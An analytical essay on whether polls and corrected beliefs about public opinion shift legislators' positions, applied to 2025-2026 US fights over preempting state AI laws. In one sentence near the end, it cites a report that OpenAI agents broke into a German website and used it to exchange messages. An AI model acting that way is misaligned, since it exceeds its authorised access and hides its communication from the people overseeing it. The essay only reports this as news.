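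Public opinion can affect officials' stated views even on war. *Atomic Responsiveness* reports an experiment on British parliamentarians and on American and British government employees in policy roles, using realistic scenarios that varied the level of public support for a nuclear strike. High public support made participants notably more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a country that had none. It had less effect on their willingness to endorse retaliation for a nuclear attack.

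Correcting legislators' beliefs about the other party's voters can also change the legislators' own attitudes. Druckman, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting misperceptions of out-partisans decreases American legislators' support for undemocratic practices*, surveyed 534 state legislators in summer 2022. The survey used scales from 0 to 100 to measure dislike of the other party, support for partisan violence, and support for undemocratic practices such as refusing to accept an election their party lost.

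Before giving their own answers, legislators estimated how an average voter would answer. The researchers randomly chose whether each legislator estimated the views of their own party's voters or the other party's, and whether they then saw the true figure.

Legislators guessed that the other party's voters would score 48 on support for undemocratic practices and that their own party's voters would score 19. The public's average was 26. Among legislators who guessed about the other party, those who then saw the true figure scored 7.8 on their own support for undemocratic practices, while those who didn't see it scored 11.3.

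That is a 31% drop, but only 3.5 points on the scale, because few legislators supported such practices to begin with. Dislike of the other party fell by about five points, though the evidence for that drop is slightly weaker. There was no statistically significant change in support for violence.

The legislators also seem to have absorbed the correct figures. Among those who were not shown them, legislators who thought the other party's voters were more hostile tended to be more hostile themselves (a correlation of 0.46). Among those who were shown them, the correlation between their original guess and their own hostility was only 0.17.

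These results may not hold for legislators in general or last, because only 7.8% of those invited took part and the researchers measured attitudes immediately after the correction. A legislator who thinks the other side is willing to cheat has a reason to excuse cheating by their own side. The correction weakens that reason, but AI policy has no obvious equivalent. The closest might be telling Democratic legislators that most Republican voters also want more AI regulation, which could make them more willing to look for Republican co-sponsors.

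In another experiment, politicians kept the same policy views after learning that they were wrong about their constituents' finances. Thal (2023), in *Do Political Elites Have Accurate Perceptions of Social Conditions?*, surveyed 1,265 candidates for state legislatures. The candidates tended to overestimate how many people were struggling, although Thal had suspected that politicians oppose help for people on low incomes partly because they underestimate it. Republicans did underestimate how many people in their state were financially insecure (unable to cover a $400 emergency, for example).

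Thal then told a random group of candidates how their estimates compared with the true figures and asked them about policies such as welfare spending. Their views were similar to those of candidates who had received no correction. Yet candidates who perceived more hardship had very different policy views from those who perceived less, Thal told Grossmann (2024) in *Elites misperceive the public*. From survey data alone, researchers could easily have concluded that correcting the perceptions would change the policy views. They could make the same mistake if they found a link between legislators' estimates of worry about AI and their support for regulation.

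Thal's result is weak evidence about the effect of polls, because the candidates learned about constituents' circumstances, not their opinions. Thal told Grossmann that politicians' beliefs about public opinion, their own judgement of a policy and their chances of re-election may matter more to them than how common a problem is. If so, telling legislators how many local jobs AI has replaced would probably influence them less than telling them how many constituents want AI regulated.

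### Do they change their votes?

In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals for a special legislative session in the summer of 2008. They gave a randomly chosen half of the state's legislators their districts' results. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents' opinions.

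Butler and Nickerson conclude that legislators would like to follow public opinion more closely than they normally do, and can if they have good information about it. If they are right, some New Mexico legislators had been about to vote against their districts because they misjudged opinion there, not because of donors or their own convictions. Alternatively, the survey may have made legislators feel watched. A legislator who knows that researchers have measured opinion in the district may expect someone to compare it with their vote, and so might respond to the survey even if it told them nothing new.

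The experiment covered spending proposals in one session of one small legislature. New Mexico has 112 legislators, so at most 56 could have received the results. The survey was large, but if respondents were spread evenly over the state's 70 House districts, each district would have about 150, with a margin of error of eight points. That is accurate enough to show a clear majority, but not to show which side has the majority when opinion is closely divided.

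Legislators also talk to each other, which makes the effect harder to measure. Coppock (2014), in *Information Spillovers*, points out that the original analysis didn't account for legislators sharing what they learned. Suppose half of all legislators would have voted with their districts without any survey. If receiving the results raised that share to 70%, and hearing about them from colleagues raised it to 60% among those who didn't receive them, the experiment would show an effect of 10 points when the true effect was 20.

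### Why the results differ

The experiments differed in how the information reached politicians and in what they had to decide afterwards.

| Experiment | How politicians got the information | What they then decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler and Nickerson | Researchers gave them results for their district | How to vote in a special session | Votes moved towards district opinion |
| Kalla and Porter | They had to open a dashboard | No particular vote | Few opened it, and those who did were no more accurate |
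| Belgian members of parliament | Researchers showed it during a survey | What position to take on one proposal | Members unsure of re-election adapted |
| Druckman and colleagues | It appeared after their own estimate | How to answer questions about democracy | Support for undemocratic practices fell |
| Thal | It appeared after their own estimate | How to answer questions about social policy | Little change |

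How the information is delivered explains part of the difference, since people see a dashboard only if they choose to open it, while everyone still answering a survey sees a figure placed in the middle of it. A personal briefing may work even better. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Adam Zelizer describes meeting about 75 members of a Southern state legislature and briefing each on four bills chosen at random from sixteen.

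Zelizer's briefings were about the bills, but a researcher could use the same design to test briefings on public opinion about AI. Each legislator is briefed on some bills but not others, and their behaviour on the rest provides a comparison, so even a small legislature yields about 300 cases with a briefing and 900 without.

If delivery is what matters, most legislators will ignore an emailed link to a national AI poll but take in a district figure that someone hands them. Campaign groups already publish district figures, as the Tech Oversight Project did in *Obernolte and Trahan’s Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026). We can't tell from a press release whether the figures change legislators' beliefs or votes, because there is no comparable group of legislators who didn't receive them. Delivery can't be the whole explanation, since Thal showed candidates the correct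 figures directly and their policy views stayed much the same.

Timing may matter as well. In New Mexico, the survey covered proposals that legislators were about to vote on, so they could use the results immediately. This suggests that a poll on AI would have the most effect shortly before a vote on a single state bill. It would have less effect in Congress if leaders attached preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill, because a member who learned that constituents opposed preemption still wouldn't know whether they wanted the whole bill to fail.

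The timing of a poll may also matter. In a separate experiment on American adults, Butler and Dynes found that people who had to explain their position on an issue became much more likely to discount opposing opinions. If legislators react the same way, a poll would do more good before they give speeches on an AI bill than afterwards.

The New Mexico and dashboard experiments differed in both delivery and timing, so comparing them can't show which mattered more. Researchers could find out by randomly splitting legislators into four equal groups and sending each group AI polling as either a figure or a link, either just before a vote or several months earlier.

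Politicians with settled positions have less reason to change them. Welfare spending has divided American politicians for decades, which may be why Thal's corrections had so little effect. Positions on AI were much less settled when Jacobson and colleagues studied state legislators, and local officials' views changed quickly soon afterwards. If this explanation is right, seeing polls should change more politicians' minds about AI than about welfare or abortion.

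That advantage may be shrinking as national politicians take sides. *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from New York University's CSMaP research centre, reports that state legislators follow both their constituents and national politicians when choosing which issues to address, but that politically engaged partisans in their own states influence them more. A Republican state legislator who learns that most of the district wants AI regulated may therefore still side with President Trump and active local Republicans if they oppose state rules.

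Correcting legislators' beliefs could also have no effect if they see competing figures. Druckman (2023), in *Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support*, found that correcting citizens' beliefs about the other party had no effect when the citizens also received competing information. Legislators may react differently, but they will often see competing polls on AI, since both companies and campaign groups publicize their own.

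A European research project has planned an experiment that could help explain which types of public opinion information politicians trust. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, the team was designing the experiment for interviews in 2025 and intended to vary the type of information politicians received. The description does not mention AI.

Corrections also do little for people who were already nearly right. In the survey by Druckman and colleagues, corrections had larger effects on legislators with more exaggerated beliefs about the other party. A poll showing that 68% of people want more AI regulation would surprise a legislator who had guessed 40%, but not one who had guessed 65%. Nobody has measured legislators' estimates, so it is unclear how many would learn anything from such a poll.

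Accurate information could make some legislators less likely to act. A legislator who supports an AI bill mainly because they expect voters to punish inaction might lose interest after learning that about 1% of voters call AI their most important issue. The same poll could also show that more constituents want regulation than the legislator thought but fewer will base their vote on it, which would push the legislator in opposite directions.

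## Have politicians changed position on AI after seeing where voters stand?

Some politicians have moved towards what polls show voters want on AI, but in the best-documented cases, other causes explain the move at least as well as politicians realising they had misjudged voters. The Senate struck out a ban on state AI laws while Republican governors were fighting it. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, stopped proposing to override stronger state laws after a campaign group polled her district, but her party had also won control of Congress by then. Tom Perriello, a Democratic candidate for Congress, says he misjudged voters, but he found out by meeting them, not from a poll.

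### The Senate's vote on state AI laws

In 2025, Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to President Trump's spending and tax bill. The House passed the bill with the moratorium, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. Under the moratorium, states that regulated AI would have lost access to $500 million in federal money for broadband and AI projects, according to Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*.

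The vote matched public opinion. In a national poll that April, Eichen and colleagues found that 58% of Americans wanted the government to regulate AI strictly, including 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. But they don't claim that opinion decided the vote, and their article appeared after it. Their question also didn't ask whether states or Congress should regulate AI, so someone who wanted strict national rules could have supported the moratorium as a way to get them.

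Senators were also under pressure from other politicians. Seventeen Republican governors publicly opposed the moratorium, as did state legislators and attorneys general. These officials had their own reasons to oppose it, since it would have reduced their power and put their funding at risk. A Republican senator could have voted to remove the moratorium to help a governor, without considering voters. Or the senator may have taken the governor's objection as a sign of what voters thought, since the same voters elect both.

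Bargaining helps explain why the vote was so lopsided. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter in the Senate, had negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee. Blackburn then withdrew her support, arguing that it could still let technology companies exploit children and artists. After the deal collapsed, Cruz voted to remove the moratorium too. The 99 votes therefore don't show how many senators opposed the idea, or how many had learned that voters opposed it.

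Senators whose states needed the broadband money tied to the moratorium had another reason to oppose it, even if they didn't care about AI. According to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, the Senate Commerce Committee had tied the moratorium to the money because of concerns that the original version broke the Byrd rule, which keeps most non-budget measures out of this kind of bill.

House members had to accept or reject the whole bill, while senators could vote on the moratorium alone, so the different outcomes don't show that senators understood voters better.

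### Preemption after the Senate vote

The White House then tried to put the same ban into a defence bill. When that failed, it ordered the Justice Department to go after states with AI laws, according to Trahan (2026, *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*). Trump's executive order also told advisers to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework to Congress (Toscano and Stone, 2026, *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*). The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move towards preempting state AI laws since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast (2026, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*).

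The administration's persistence doesn't show that it misread voters. Trahan, who opposes its policy, writes that the administration has consistently argued that America would lose its lead to China if it adopted even basic rules. An official who believes that has a reason to pursue preemption even knowing it is unpopular.

Opponents of preemption have used polls alongside other kinds of lobbying. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology, publicized an Echelon Insights poll of 1,022 voters in the same month that it led 77 organizations in urging congressional leaders to reject a ban on state AI laws, according to its release, *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban on State AI*. That overlap would make it impossible to tell whether a member of Congress who changed sides that month did so because of the poll or the 77 organizations.

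Some of these polls are also meant to show members how their position could lose them votes. Toscano and Stone surveyed almost 6,200 people for the Institute for Family Studies, which had already publicly opposed preemption. They focused on six states, five of them Republican. They described a local candidate to each respondent, choosing the candidate's party and one of three positions on AI at random, and asked whether that position would make the respondent more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

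Republican-leaning voters across the country were fairly neutral about candidates who supported limits on state AI regulation, but those in Michigan and Louisiana were much less willing to vote for one. Toscano and Stone advise taking what people say about switching their votes "with a grain of salt". Even members who believed the survey could respond in different ways, since a Republican from Louisiana would have more reason to worry than most Republicans.

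### The polls in two members' districts

In May 2026, the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for tighter rules on technology companies, commissioned polls in the districts of Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Both members were negotiating a national AI bill.

Public Policy Polling surveyed 866 likely primary voters in Obernolte's district on May 14–15, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. The table gives the main results from its *California CD 23 Survey Results* (2026).

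| Proposal, as the pollster described it | For | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaken state laws against AI's most dangerous harms | 16% | 56% | 29% |
| Weaken state laws protecting children from harmful chatbots | 17% | 58% | 25% |
| Speed up data centre permits by bypassing local communities | 14% | 60% | 26% |

The questions were heavily slanted. The first described a bill by Obernolte that would "weaken or water down" California laws against harms "including massive loss to human life, biological weapons, and chemical weapons". The question on data centres followed a statement that they had raised household utility bills by as much as 52% in Southern California. Few people would choose to weaken protection against biological weapons, so it is perhaps surprising that 29% were unsure.

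The first question also assumed an answer to the point in dispute, which was whether a national law would weaken protection or replace uneven state rules with a common standard. Obernolte and Trahan didn't publish their draft until three weeks after this survey. The draft included measures against catastrophic risks, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). A fair question would have described both the state rules voters would lose and the federal rules they would gain.

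The Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte’s Constituents Oppose Congressman’s Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) presented the findings as the views of Obernolte's "surveyed constituents", although the sample consisted of likely primary voters, more than a third of whom were over 65. Still, Obernolte couldn't dismiss the results as the views of Democrats, because Republicans made up 41% of the sample. Even if everyone who wanted to weaken the laws on dangerous harms was a Republican, they would be only about two-fifths of the Republicans surveyed.

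Public Policy Polling surveyed 637 likely voters in Trahan's district on May 19–20 (margin of error 3.9 points). According to the Tech Oversight Project's *Trahan's Constituents Oppose Congresswoman's Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026), 63% opposed weakening laws on catastrophic AI risk, 71% opposed weakening chatbot laws, and 51% had serious concerns about Trahan backing policies supported by the technology executives who were funding Trump's campaign and his White House ballroom.

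A less slanted statewide poll also found strong support for AI safety rules. MassINC Polling Group's *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* (2026) reports a survey of 1,264 registered voters conducted between June 23 and July 1. In it, 79% supported and 12% opposed Massachusetts rules similar to those in New York and California, which require the largest AI companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Anthropic paid for the poll and also has a stake in the issue, though it is a very different sponsor from the Tech Oversight Project. Neither poll's published results show what share of voters would accept a federal law that replaced state rules with equally strong ones.

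The Tech Oversight Project also asked how a candidate's position on AI would affect people's votes. In Obernolte's district, 43% said they would be less likely to support a candidate who had voted to weaken "potentially life-saving AI guardrails", and in Trahan's, 58% said the same of a candidate who supported weakening the laws on catastrophic risk. These figures probably overstate the electoral danger, since the experiment on data centres described earlier found that asking directly about an issue's influence inflates the answer. But they could still frighten a member into changing position, even one who already knew what the district thought and so had no misjudgement to correct.

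### What Trahan and Obernolte did next

The two members' plans for state laws changed twice in the following six months.

| Version of the bill | Effect on state AI laws | What had happened shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| Joint draft, June 4 | Three-year preemption | The Tech Oversight Project published both polls; groups lobbied and advertised against preemption |
| FRONTIER Act, July 23 | Narrower preemption | Industry, labour and civil society groups objected to the draft |
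| Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, summary published November 19 | No override of stronger state laws | Democrats won both houses of Congress |

Trahan and Obernolte went ahead with their joint draft on June 4, after the Tech Oversight Project had published its poll results for California on May 22 and Massachusetts on June 1. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported the release the same day. The preemption clause covered state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Tech Oversight Project argued that companies could also use the clause to escape other laws, including protections against discrimination.

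Trahan also faced pressure from advocacy groups and colleagues. In late May, more than 40 child safety, labour, environmental and watchdog groups had urged her to reject any deal that included state AI laws. In the week of the draft, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, began running advertisements in Massachusetts against preemption, Roll Call reported. The co-chairs of a House commission on AI, including the Democrat Ted Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*.

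At first, Trahan defended the draft by saying that Congress needed to act quickly. She was already open to changing it by June 9, when she told reporters she would not have started the work "if I didn't believe that something needs to happen this year", according to Bloomberg Government's *Bipartisan AI Framework Open to Changes, Key House Democrat Says* (2026).

Three Republicans and three Democrats, including Obernolte and Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In a release carried by Capitol Releases, Trahan's office said they had used seven weeks of stakeholder feedback to narrow the preemption clause. Obernolte wanted a uniform national standard to prevent a patchwork of state laws, according to his office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). He could hold that view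 regardless of what his constituents thought about AI.

The consumer group Public Knowledge backed the new version, as Trahan's office announced in *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*. But Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that it still overrode state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

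The larger change came after the election. Trahan published a summary of her updated bill on November 19, according to Targeted News Service. By December 4, Congress had three major bills on the most advanced AI systems, none of which would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Obernolte was not formally a sponsor of Trahan's new version, but Trahan said they were still talking.

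In her December 1 article, Trahan gives two reasons for updating the bill: months of feedback from stakeholders and the growing risk from AI, including the possibility that AI systems will improve themselves. She also argues that voters want action, citing exit polls and the local votes on data centres.

Trahan also writes that the safety requirements in the July bill had once seemed "the best we could hope for in a Republican-controlled Congress". This suggests that she wanted a stronger bill all along and compromised to get Republican votes. If so, the election changed what she thought she could pass rather than what she believed about her constituents.

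Her explanation may be incomplete, since a politician who retreats under pressure would rather credit stakeholders than a hostile poll. But even if we disregard her explanation, the sequence of events is weak evidence that the poll mattered, because legislators publish early drafts partly to find out what needs changing. Suppose legislators narrow six out of ten such drafts before introducing them as bills. A campaign group that polled the sponsors' districts in ten cases would then see about six sponsors narrow their drafts, even if none of them had read a poll.

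Comparing the two members doesn't strengthen the case that the polls influenced them either. Both had unfavourable polls in their districts and signed the narrower bill in July, but by early December only Trahan had put her name to a version that preserved stronger state laws. The election is a simpler explanation for this difference than the polls, because it gave her party more power and Obernolte's less. But the two also represent very different districts and may disagree about preemption.

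Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, whose districts the two polls didn't cover, reached the same position as Trahan. They published a discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, that also leaves stronger state laws in place. They may never have supported preemption, so the draft isn't evidence that they changed their minds. But Hashim and colleagues see the agreement between the bills as "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable", and a shift that broad is more likely to have come from the election or alarming news about AI than from polls in two districts.

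Legislators had plenty of alarming news about AI to react to. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) described how OpenAI agents had broken into a German website and used it to exchange messages. A legislator who read that in September could have decided that states needed their own AI laws without learning anything new about voters.

### Candidates in the 2026 campaign

Perriello's account is the clearest example of a politician correcting a belief about voters and AI. He had long been interested in AI's effects, but when he launched his campaign in December 2025, he decided to spend the first few months building trust by talking about the cost of groceries, healthcare, rent and childcare before he raised AI. "I was wrong," Perriello (2026) writes in *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta*. Voters asked him about AI at every event in his first week.

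Perriello describes realizing that voters wanted to talk about AI sooner than he had expected, but he doesn't describe changing his position on it. His new belief may also have been inaccurate. People who come to campaign events follow politics more closely than most, and only about 1% of voters named AI as their top issue in polls that May and June. AI could still have come up at every event if only a few people in each room asked about it. Perriello was also writing as a candidate, with an interest in seeming to listen.

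Some candidates may have avoided AI even though they knew what voters wanted. Common Dreams' *'F\*ck the Consultants'* (2026) quotes a critic who called it "wild" that candidates were avoiding an issue with broad support in both parties, for fear of attack ads from super PACs. If the critic is right, another poll would have told these candidates little. But they could also have stayed quiet because they or their consultants thought voters cared more about prices. The critic was describing other people's motives, so the remark doesn't show which explanation is right.

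Inaction by members of Congress is also hard to interpret. Irwin reported that Congress was doing little work on AI bills in early September, while concern about AI safety was growing. The Senate was in recess until September 14. Some members may have thought voters were indifferent to AI, but others may have known about voters' worries and had no opportunity to vote on a bill.

Some Republicans have also begun to cite voters' worries. According to Hashim and colleagues, Representative Nathaniel Moran argues that Republicans who want to win in 2028 should respond to those worries with safeguards that still let the country move quickly. Moran evidently believes that many voters are worried, but his argument doesn't show when he came to believe this or whether he previously supported a different policy.

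As described earlier, opposition to data centres spread among candidates of both parties during the campaign, but candidates who joined in could have been responding to their opponents rather than to polls. Once one candidate in a race attacks data centres, the other has a reason to do the same, even if their estimate of what voters think hasn't changed.

What politicians do when few people are watching can help show whether they changed position because they learned what voters want or because they came under new pressure. Members who have learned that their constituents want AI regulated, and want to represent them, should support regulation in private negotiations and on obscure amendments as well as in recorded votes, while members who only fear a campaign group's next advertisement have much less reason to support it out of public view. Trahan's bill and the Senate vote were both highly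 visible, so neither shows which explanation is right.
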